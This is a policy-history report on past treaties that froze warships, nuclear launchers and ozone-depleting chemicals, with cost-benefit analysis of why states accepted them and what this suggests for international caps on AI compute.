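# Treaties in which states accepted costly freezes on stocks or production, and what they imply for AI compute

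## What a costly freeze is and how its cost is counted

Governments have signed several treaties that stopped them from adding to something they valued. In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed to stop building battleships, with a few listed exceptions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. In 1987 a group of states agreed to limit their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), widely used industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some arms control analysts are now considering limits on the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

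Battleships, missiles and refrigerants were all useful to states or to firms inside them, and each treaty closed off a way of getting more of that benefit. If the reasons states accepted these limits also hold for AI chips, a limit on chips is at least conceivable; otherwise, the old treaties are poor precedents.

### The vocabulary of limits

A *freeze* is a rule that a stock or a yearly output may not rise above a stated level. The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Treaty Series, 1990) began with one. From mid-1989, each party had to keep its yearly consumption of CFCs at or below its 1986 level. That level was the *baseline*, the past quantity from which negotiators calculate a limit. A *phase-down* is a dated series of falling limits that follows a freeze. The Protocol lowered the limit to 80 per cent of the baseline from July 1993 and 50 per cent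 from July 1998. A *grace period* gives some parties extra years before the limits bind them. Developing countries with low consumption got ten.

A *substitute* is another product or method that can replace the good a treaty limits, such as a refrigerant that does not deplete ozone. A *side payment* is money, technology or another concession given to a party to get it to accept the limit. The Protocol's members, for example, promised to help arrange subsidies and credits for developing countries that switched to substitutes. *Trade measures* are bans or limits on trade with states that stay outside a treaty. The Protocol required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force.

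A *ceiling*, unlike a freeze, is a fixed upper limit on a stock, which may be above or below what a state already has. The 1922 naval treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set ceilings of both kinds. The British Empire's ceiling for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) was 525,000 tons, below the 580,450 tons on its retention list, so its fleet would eventually have to shrink. Japan's ceiling was 315,000 tons, which left a little room to grow from the 301,320 tons on its list.

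Every limit also needs a unit. The naval negotiators counted *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship with crew, weapons and stores on board but without fuel or reserve feed water. The strategic arms agreement counted *launchers*, meaning missile silos, submarine tubes and similar devices. The ozone negotiators had to add different chemicals together, so they weighted each by its *ozone-depleting potential* (ODP), its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 of a tonne.

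The naval and ozone rows of the table below come from the two treaty texts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022) gives the scope and five-year term of the 1972 agreement. The US State Department (1972) called that agreement "limited in scope and time" in the letter submitting it to the president.

| Treaty | What it limited | Unit | Duration | Who bore the cost |
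|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Tons of standard displacement | To 31 December 1936; almost no new capital ships for the first ten years | Mainly the American, British and Japanese navies, with the yards and taxpayers behind their unfinished ships |
| Interim Agreement on strategic arms, 1972 | Land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Launchers | Five years | The two governments, mostly as options given up; neither had to stop work on a land-based launcher |
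| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production and consumption of five CFCs and three halons (bromine-based chemicals) | Tonnes weighted by ODP | No end date | Makers and users of the chemicals, in industrial countries first |

### Net cost

The last column depends on a treaty's *net cost* to a party, which is what the party loses compared with what it would have had without the treaty. Nobody can observe that alternative. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) built their argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* on the same comparison, calling a treaty "deep" to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They offered two methods for estimating what would have happened without a treaty, and admitted that both are crude. One uses the state of affairs at signing, and the other projects forward the yearly change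 before signing.

The measured cost of a freeze depends almost entirely on which of those methods is used. A pure freeze costs nothing compared with the position at signing, because nobody gives up anything they hold, but it can cost a great deal compared with a rising trend. The compute (processing capacity) used to train leading AI models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre. If that pace had continued, a cap on training runs at their existing level would have left developers, two years later, with a sixteenth of the compute they would otherwise have used.

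In a hypothetical example, two navies each have ten battleships and are about to build an eleventh for 40 million. Only their relative strength matters, and each would pay 60 million to avoid being one ship behind. If the first navy cancels alone, it saves 40 million but falls one ship behind, so its net cost is 20 million. If both cancel, neither falls behind and each saves 40 million.

Real battleships have other uses, such as guarding trade routes against a third navy that never signed. Suppose the first navy values that use at 40 million, the same amount it saves by not building the ship. The net cost of the joint freeze is then zero. But if the yard has already spent 25 million on the hull, cancelling saves only the remaining 15 million, and the navy is 25 million worse off. If parliament was going to refuse the money anyway, the treaty costs the navy nothing, even if the announcement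 is painful.

Japan's position in 1922 was somewhat like this. The head of its delegation, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return for limits on Japan's, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The reduced threat from the American fleet partly made up for the ships Japan gave up.

The ozone treaty's members later adopted a net-cost rule. The *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out what the treaty's fund will pay for in developing countries. The fund covers only incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of moving away from the controlled chemicals. These include the costs of patents, converting factories, retraining, and plants that are retired early or forced to stand idle. The fund's managers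 subtract any savings from the change, and they pay extra running costs only for a transition period. A later UNEP document on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of replacement chemicals, makes firms eligible even if they had already converted once to get away from CFCs, so the fund measures a firm's loss from its current position, whatever help it had before.

### Weapons and commercial goods

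The same accounting gives different results for two kinds of goods. Limits on weapons save public money, and the preamble of the 1922 treaty lists "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims. But states lose security, jobs in the yards and factories, and the money already spent on things the treaty forbids them to finish. The American scrapping list of 1922 includes thirteen ships with an age of zero.

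Limits on commercial goods reduce output and profit, and they save the treasury little. The losses fall on firms and their customers, who can lobby against the limits.

The families also differ in how much a rival's restraint is worth. Security is largely relative, so when a rival cancels its ship too, a state regains much of the security it lost by cancelling its own. Output is mostly not relative, and a country that makes fewer refrigerators is short of refrigerators whether or not its neighbour also makes fewer. The neighbour's restraint still helps by stopping foreign firms from taking over the market, but it does not replace the missing goods. Substitutes therefore offset much of the loss in a commercial freeze, as reciprocity does in a weapons treaty.

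AI accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, belong to both families. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that private industry mostly develops and that has mostly non-military uses. But they also call the most capable models dual-use, because the same general abilities could help someone mount a cyber, chemical or biological attack. The US government treated the chips as a strategic good when it restricted their export to China in October 2022. A *compute cap*, an agreed limit on the stock of accelerators or on the computation used to train a model, would therefore reduce both a state's security and its output. If its rival accepted the same cap, the state would recover much of the lost security but not the lost output.

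### When a state joins

A state has reason to join a freeze when the harm averted, the payments received and the penalties avoided together exceed its cost after substitutes. As an inequality:

H + S + P > C

H is the harm the state avoids by joining. S is the side payments it receives, P is what it would lose by staying outside, for instance through trade measures, and C is its net cost after substitutes have reduced the cost as far as possible.

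In an invented example, a freeze would cost a country's chemical industry 100 million, and substitutes would recover 70 million of that, so C is 30 million. The country expects 10 million of averted harm and a payment of 5 million. That total of 15 million is less than C, so it stays out. If the members threaten to close their markets to outsiders, which would cost the country 20 million, the total in favor of joining rises to 35 million and it joins. It would join without the threat if a better substitute recovered 90 million, because C would fall to 10 million. Phase-downs and grace periods also lower C, because they let old equipment wear out and give substitutes time to improve.

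H covers only the harm that the state's own membership prevents. If the others will go ahead regardless, a small country can stay out and still enjoy nearly the whole benefit, which is why P matters so much. Where the benefit consists of a rival's restraint, an analyst should count it only once, either as harm averted or as a reduction in C. UNEP's cost list includes a similar warning against double-counting.

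Lamberth and Scharre use a shorter test for weapons, in which states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, including its power to destabilise. They say limits succeed most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable". Their main example is that most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the states that own nuclear weapons have kept them. In terms of the inequality, this means C has usually been small where limits succeeded. The naval treaty is awkward for this view because it ended construction of the most expensive warships of the day. It may still fit if C is counted net of the rival's matching sacrifice, as in the example of the invented navies.

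Lamberth and Scharre add conditions that the inequality leaves out: clear rules, a way to check that others comply, and few enough parties. A state that joins may also still cheat. In the invented example, a navy that builds in secret after its rival has cancelled could gain an advantage worth more than it costs. Downs and colleagues conclude that a treaty holds only if the punishment for cheating at least offsets the gain, and that deeper treaties need heavier punishment.

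### What signed treaties cannot show

States choose which treaties to sign, so we can't assume that the features shared by the three treaties in the table are what made them work. Scholars in what Downs and colleagues call the "managerial" school had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept this finding but explain it by noting that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They compare these states to school orchestras that have lost their rehearsal time but still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces. Someone who counted only the mistakes would wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

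They count two of the three main cases among the easy ones. The 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction, let the Soviet Union finish those it was building, and allowed both sides to add submarine missiles. They cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol largely formalized cuts that producers were already willing to make, and they note that most of the reduction in emissions came before ratification. They regard the Washington treaty as ambitious, and as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems.

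That reading is open to dispute. The paper acknowledges that its argument "fizzles" if states seldom face a real temptation to cheat, and nobody can directly observe how strong the temptation was. It also concedes that some deep agreements have lasted without much enforcement, including the nuclear and conventional arms cuts at the end of the Cold War. It is tentative about those cuts because the natural comparison is with a Soviet state that soon ceased to exist. The study also stops at 1996, only seven years after the Montreal Protocol took effect.

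The same problem affects the question of why states sign. Suppose rich countries offer the same side payments in ten negotiations, and three end in treaties. Someone who reads only those three treaties may well conclude that payments work, but the seven failures would show that payments were not enough. Signed treaties can show what accompanied agreement, but learning what made it possible also requires evidence from refusals and collapsed talks, and some estimate of what the signatories would have done without a treaty.

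Case histories of the naval, strategic arms and ozone treaties come first. They can establish who gave up what, in which order, and what reasons negotiators gave, but not what would have happened without the treaty. Comparison cases follow: freezes that other states paid for, freezes that broke down, and freezes that governments discussed but never agreed. Next come cost estimates and statistical studies, which put numbers on what would have happened without a treaty and depend heavily on how they construct that alternative. Game-theory models then show which combinations of payments, penalties and threats could sustain a costly agreement, given assumptions about what states want. Evidence on AI comes last, first from the chip market and then from the diplomatic record. No signed freeze on compute exists to study, so the terms of the inequality have to come from prices, forecasts and what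 governments have so far said and done.

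## Case history: limits on warships, 1922 to 1936

Britain came out of the First World War with the strongest navy in the world. The United States was building a battle fleet to match it, and Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers to deter the Americans. Japan's planners also wanted all sixteen ships to be less than eight years old (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*), so the building would never really have stopped. By 1921 all three economies were in a slump. President Warren Harding invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference on armaments in Washington, which opened on 12 November 1921.

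### The American offer

The secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, used his opening speech to propose scrapping a large part of all three fleets. Peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on armaments, and Hughes saw no point in more resolutions. In the speech, which the Senate printed with Harding's welcome as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he argued that one building programme always leads to another, and that "there is only one adequate way out and that is to end it now". He wanted ten years without new capital ships, and limits based on each navy's existing strength, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships.

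| Hughes's proposal | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (about 411,000 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (about 289,000 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun. The Associated Press, in *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), called the plan more drastic than "the most ardent advocate" of disarmament had dared to hope, and put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four new British ships but the ship count does not, so the correct count was 70.

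The United States offered to give up more unfinished work than any other state. It had spent over $330 million on the capital ships it was building, and some were more than 80 per cent complete.

Hughes proposed limits on smaller vessels too. Britain and the United States would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan three-fifths of those amounts. He proposed no limit on aircraft, which he thought impracticable because builders could easily adapt some commercial aircraft for naval use. AI chips raise the same difficulty because firms buy them mostly for civilian work.

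### The treaty's terms

The treaty that the five powers signed on 6 February 1922 kept the freeze on capital ships and dropped the limits on total cruiser, destroyer and submarine tonnage. The UK Treaty Series text gives these figures, in tons of standard displacement for the ceilings and in each navy's own older measure for the ships it kept:

| Power | Capital ships kept | Capital-ship ceiling | Aircraft-carrier ceiling |
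|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650, rising to 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450, falling to 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. No power could lay down a capital ship until 12 November 1931, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement after 17. Tables attached to the treaty listed the ships each navy would start and scrap each year to 1942. Under this schedule, the American and British fleets would each have ended with 15 capital ships and the Japanese with nine.

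The treaty also named the ships to be scrapped. From the treaty's entry into force, owners had six months to make each ship useless for fighting, by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either its side armour or its engines, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The US Senate consented in March 1922, but these periods began only on 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States.

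The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each navy had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing. For each new ship, it also had to report the date the keel was laid, the dimensions and the displacement. Battleships are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily check their exact weight, and some navies later took advantage of that.

In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on listed Pacific territories and to leave existing ones as they were. The American list covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians but left out Hawaii. The British list covered Hong Kong and British islands east of 110 degrees east longitude, which left Britain free to build at Singapore, a few degrees to the west. Japan's list included Formosa (Taiwan), the Kuriles and the Bonin Islands.

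### Who bore the losses

Hughes's list contained 34 new capital ships, including eight that Japan had only planned. Three entered service as battleships, four became aircraft carriers, and the other 27 were never completed. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* counts 14 of the 34 as capital ships that Japan abandoned, including two hulls that Japan later turned into carriers.

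No state paid another for its losses under the treaty, which has no fund or clause on compensation. Each government decided for itself whom to help. Japan's government borrowed to pay gratuities to the officers and men it discharged because of the treaty, as William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the British parliament (Hansard, 1925).

Nothing in the treaty required governments to compensate shipyards and armour makers for lost orders. Under its replacement tables, British yards could start two battleships in 1922 and then none until 1931. American yards could start none before 1931, and in 1930 the powers pushed the date back to 1937. Plants that could roll thick armour plate had few customers besides navies. The two great British armament firms, Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, merged their arms and shipbuilding businesses in 1927, and the Philadelphia shipbuilder William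 Cramp & Sons closed its yard the same year. The treaty was only part of the cause, since merchant shipbuilding was also in trouble.

Taxpayers gained, most clearly in Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Army spending came on top of that. In March 1921 the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* reported that the budget gave half the national revenue to armaments, and that it passed with a resolution warning about "the growing difficulty of making a living". By 1924–25, on Bridgeman's figures, the navy took about 15 per cent of state spending in Japan and about 7 per cent in Britain, though one British member objected that interest on the war debt made Britain's percentage misleading. The two Japanese percentages may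 use different definitions of the budget, but the fall is too large for that alone to explain it.

### Why each power accepted

Harding told Hughes, "We'll talk sweetly and patiently" at first, but if the others refused, "it's a race!" According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he also wanted the offer to be drastic enough to secure support in Congress for building warships if any European power refused it. Congress had already disapproved of the previous administration's plans to expand the fleet, so a threat to outbuild Britain and Japan would have been weak on its own. A generous offer made the threat stronger, because a foreign refusal could have changed minds in Congress.

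The same doubt about Congress means that the United States may have given up less than it seems. If Congress was going to stop paying for the ships, some of the 15 might never have been finished, though nobody can say how many.

Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, did not want to give up naval supremacy, and at first said he would rather pawn his shirt than let America dominate the seas. But British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and the owners of the popular press were campaigning against battleships. He also feared that competing with the Americans at sea would make them press harder for repayment of Britain's war debt. He appointed a new civilian head of the navy with orders to cut spending, even if "the Sea Lords must be told to go to hell".

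Goldstein, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, also cites the strain on the British empire from revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan. The most important comparison, given in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, is that Britain risked coming third in an unlimited naval race, while the American proposal guaranteed it equality in capital ships. Britain also kept its freedom to build cruisers, which it needed more than the other powers did to guard long trade routes.

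Japan's delegation was divided. Its naval planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength, and Hughes offered 60. The planners expected to fight the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet afterwards. If the Americans had 100 ships split evenly between the oceans, a Japanese fleet of 70 would meet the first 50 with a lead of seven to five. A fleet of 60 would have a lead of only six to five, which the planners thought too small to leave enough ships for the second battle.

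The head of Japan's delegation, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, had won approval for the large building programme himself, but he now thought the country could not afford it. He complained that national wealth had not grown in line with naval spending and said he was at his "wit's end". The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921, and the government was hoping for American loans. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister as the conference opened, told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and have "a little surplus for the future", as The National Interest reports. A naval commentator in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) thought a halt might save Japan from ruin, or from starting a war early to justify what it had spent.

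Several concessions made the 60 per cent ratio easier for Japan to accept. The most valuable was probably the freeze on bases. A fleet crossing the Pacific needs docks and fuel at the far end, so a ban on new bases in the Philippines and Guam was worth many battleships to Japan.

The dispute over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* led to four more new battleships under a treaty meant to stop building. Hughes had listed the *Mutsu* for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but Japan, where schoolchildren had given money towards it, insisted on keeping it. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans in return completed two battleships that were already over 90 per cent finished, and the British, who had none under construction, won the right to build two new ones. Japan scrapped an older ship, the *Settsu*, while the United States scrapped two ships and Britain four.

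The treaty's rules on aircraft carriers reduced the losses further. They let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and use hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap, "in order to effect economy". The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Hughes had proposed a carrier ceiling of 80,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, and the treaty raised it to 135,000. This left the powers room to build the ships that would later replace the battleship, though few admirals expected that at the time.

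During the talks, American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes's team knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept and held out for it. The Americans had little reason to concede anything Japan did not insist on, which suggests that the concessions on bases and the *Mutsu* mattered to Tokyo. The ratio also reflects what the Americans knew as well as relative strength, so negotiators without such intelligence might not reach a similar bargain so quickly.

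Britain and Japan also gave up their alliance, which the Americans disliked. Britain, Japan, France and the United States replaced it with a ten-year promise to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis. France asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships and settled for 175,000 after the others gave way on cruisers and submarines. When France ratified the naval treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship. Italy won formal equality with France.

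### The rivalry moves to cruisers

The cruiser talks at Washington had failed over total tonnage. Britain wanted 450,000 tons for itself, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan, and the others refused. The delegates instead limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. These limits suited the cruisers Britain was building, those Japan was planning, and American plans for the Pacific. Few admirals wanted a smaller cruiser than a rival could have, so the big navies began to compete in ships of exactly the maximum permitted size.

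Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 but failed to agree on limits for cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers for its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific, and they could not agree on a total that allowed for both. Naval officers also had more say than in 1921. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May says that Hughes's surprise offer had left the admirals in Washington powerless, and links their greater influence in later talks to the slow progress on other types of ship.

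At a more successful conference in London in 1930, the governments limited total tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also ended the exemption for carriers under 10,000 tons, under which Japan was building the small carrier *Ryūjō*. In Article 1 of the treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. This extended the ten-year building holiday to fifteen years, just as work on the first replacements was due to start.

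### Japan leaves

The London treaty set off a fight inside the Japanese navy that had been building since the Washington treaty. Through the 1920s, officers on the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, had increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry, which had accepted the limits. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace the dispute up to a "violent collision" over the London treaty. Officers who wanted a larger fleet then purged the treaty's supporters amid political violence. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaigns, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London treaty and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and tried to regain it from 1933.

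In 1934 Japan's navy demanded a drastic revision of the whole system, and the government adopted the demand. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, calls the resulting break a decisive step toward the Pacific War. Japan followed the treaty's own exit terms, which let any power end it for everyone from 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to the UK Parliament treaty record. The United States, France and Britain signed a replacement in 1936, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, but it had little effect without Japan and Italy.

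The budget argument that had persuaded Katō's generation still applied, since Japan was still poorer than the United States. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued for keeping the limits because he thought the ratio restrained the Americans more than it restrained Japan. But different people now made the decision. In 1922 a navy minister with the authority to overrule his staff had weighed the cost of the fleet against the rest of the budget. By 1934 officers who rejected the limits controlled the navy, and the civilians did not overrule them.

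### Whether the limits worked

Goldstein and Maurer's introduction sets out two verdicts on the conference, that it averted a race in "monster capital ships" and that its limits left Britain and the United States too slow to rearm in the 1930s. Harold and Margaret Sprout had already reached both conclusions in 1940, in the first serious history.

Construction dates support the claim that the treaty delayed battleship building. After Britain started two battleships in 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan laid down no more until 1937. Britain began two on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

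Tight budgets alone might have stopped warship building for a few years, since all three governments were short of money in 1921. They are a weaker explanation of why the United States built no battleships in the boom of the later 1920s, and Japan was still paying for its programme when the conference met.

The delay did not depend on perfect compliance. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons and, in the 1930s, battleships of more than 40,000, and reported them as within the limits. France exceeded its allowance of new battleship tonnage in 1935, and answered British protests by pointing to Britain's naval agreement with Germany, which had set aside the limits of the Versailles treaty. Other navies exploited the definitions. British designers filled the torpedo defences of their two new battleships with water that could pass as reserve boiler feed water, which standard displacement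 excluded. The United States justified its two overweight carriers with a clause allowing an extra 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. Most of this cheating affected the size of particular ships, and the three largest navies kept to the freeze on the number of battleships.

The charge that the treaty helped Japan is harder to settle, because it depends on what Japan would have built without one. If the United States and Japan had each kept the ships the treaty let them keep, and had also finished every ship for which they had already started work or gathered material, Japan would have had about 557,000 tons against about 1,119,000 for the United States, or half. The treaty's ceilings allowed it three-fifths. Japan would have passed three-fifths if it had also built the eight ships it had only planned, but its own navy minister thought that programme unaffordable. The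 treaty therefore probably left Japan somewhat stronger in capital ships, relative to the United States, than an unlimited race would have. It also spared Japan the expense, which is why Katō and Yamamoto liked it.

The limits do little to explain American weakness in other ships, because Congress was holding the navy back for most of that period. The navy was still below the treaty limits in 1934, when Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act to authorise building up to them. The critics have a stronger case about the Pacific bases. The treaty barred the United States from strengthening the Philippines or Guam for more than thirteen years, though Congress might not have paid for that either.

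Japan gained by leaving while others stayed. It laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937, when Britain and the United States had already begun building their first new ships to the old 35,000-ton limit. Japan's two years' notice had given both countries time to prepare to build, but they kept to limits that Japan had already rejected. During the early Cold War, sceptics of nuclear control cited this history as a reason to insist on strict enforcement, and opponents of an AI agreement have since cited it too.

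In 1973, the year after the first American and Soviet limits on missile launchers, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that the naval limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to work on carriers and submarines instead. He expected a similar shift if the two governments restricted only their longest-range nuclear weapons. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which the 1922 treaty had let Japan convert into carriers instead of scrapping, were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

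## Case history: ceilings on strategic nuclear arms since 1972

The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, five years before it signed an agreement to limit them. In both 1967 and 1972 it had 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 launch tubes on submarines. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in ICBMs, with about 1,500 according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and was building more silos.

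The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a five-year freeze on launchers, known as the Interim Agreement, and a permanent treaty limiting defences against missiles.

### The 1972 agreements

The Interim Agreement barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. The text and the negotiators' statements, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), let them finish silos already under construction and replace old missiles with newer ones, so long as no silo grew by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Neither could convert a silo for a light missile into one for a modern heavy missile, of which the Soviet Union had about 300 and the United States none. Either country could add submarine missiles only if it dismantled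 an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after swaps | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures come from a protocol to the agreement. The ICBM row is the American government's count, because the agreement contains no number for silos and the Soviet delegation never supplied one. The freeze did not cover bombers, in which the United States led by roughly three to one. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as "essentially a holding action" to allow time for further talks.

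The companion treaty limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. It let each side defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area per side. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also banned any nationwide defence.

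A government gives up less by limiting its missiles if its rival's defences are also limited. Suppose it believes that 400 of its warheads must be able to reach their targets to deter an attack. If its rival can shoot down 300, it needs to be able to launch 700. If the rival has no defence, the extra 300 add little.

Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, stated on 9 May 1972 that the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM treaty if five years passed without a fuller limit on offensive arms. No new treaty had been reached by the 1977 deadline, but the United States stayed in the ABM treaty.

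### What satellites could count, and what they could not

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government relied on "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. This was enough for counting launchers, because a silo takes many months to dig and line with concrete, and a missile submarine has to leave its building hall for open water.

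In 1983 American satellites also revealed the clearest breach of the ABM treaty, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet government denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down.

The 1972 freeze did not limit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile releases one after another towards separate targets. A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970, and in the same year each government proposed a ban that the other was sure to refuse. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet version would have stopped the United States from deploying a weapon it had already tested, while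 leaving the Soviet Union free to test its own.

The Soviet heavy missiles show how much this mattered. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for them, and the missile in service in 1972, the SS-9, usually carried one warhead. Its successor, the SS-18, went into the same silos and could carry ten:

308 launchers × 1 warhead = 308 warheads

308 launchers × 10 warheads = 3,080 warheads

The Soviet Union could therefore add 2,772 warheads without building a new launcher. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 SS-18s could deliver if every missile worked. Such an attack would leave American submarines and bombers untouched, but the possibility alarmed American planners throughout the 1970s.

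The United States was the first to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). It replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads, and put Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each into 496 submarine tubes. By official American counts, US strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,200 at the start of 1979, while Soviet warheads rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000. Henry Kissinger, who had run the 1972 negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of MIRVs.

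A limit on the number of AI accelerators would leave a similar gap, because each new generation of chips does more calculations per chip.

### From launchers to warheads

| Treaty | Missiles and bombers | Warheads | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | No total; at most ten per ICBM and 14 per submarine missile | Never ratified; both sides broadly observed it until 1986 |
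| START I, 1991 | 1,600 | 6,000 by the treaty's counting rules | In force 1994 to 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in all | 1,550 deployed | In force 2011 to 2026 |

SALT II brought bombers into the total and began to close the MIRV loophole. The treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 MIRV missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and at most 820 of those could be for ICBMs. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile held, so the negotiators relied on flight tests, which radar could follow. Once a type of missile had been tested with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever its missile held.

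The Soviet Union also had to disclose its own figures for the first time. Vladimir Semenov, its chief negotiator, is said to have told the Americans that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Ronald Reagan renounced it in 1986, citing Soviet violations that included a second new type of ICBM. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 limit by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber.

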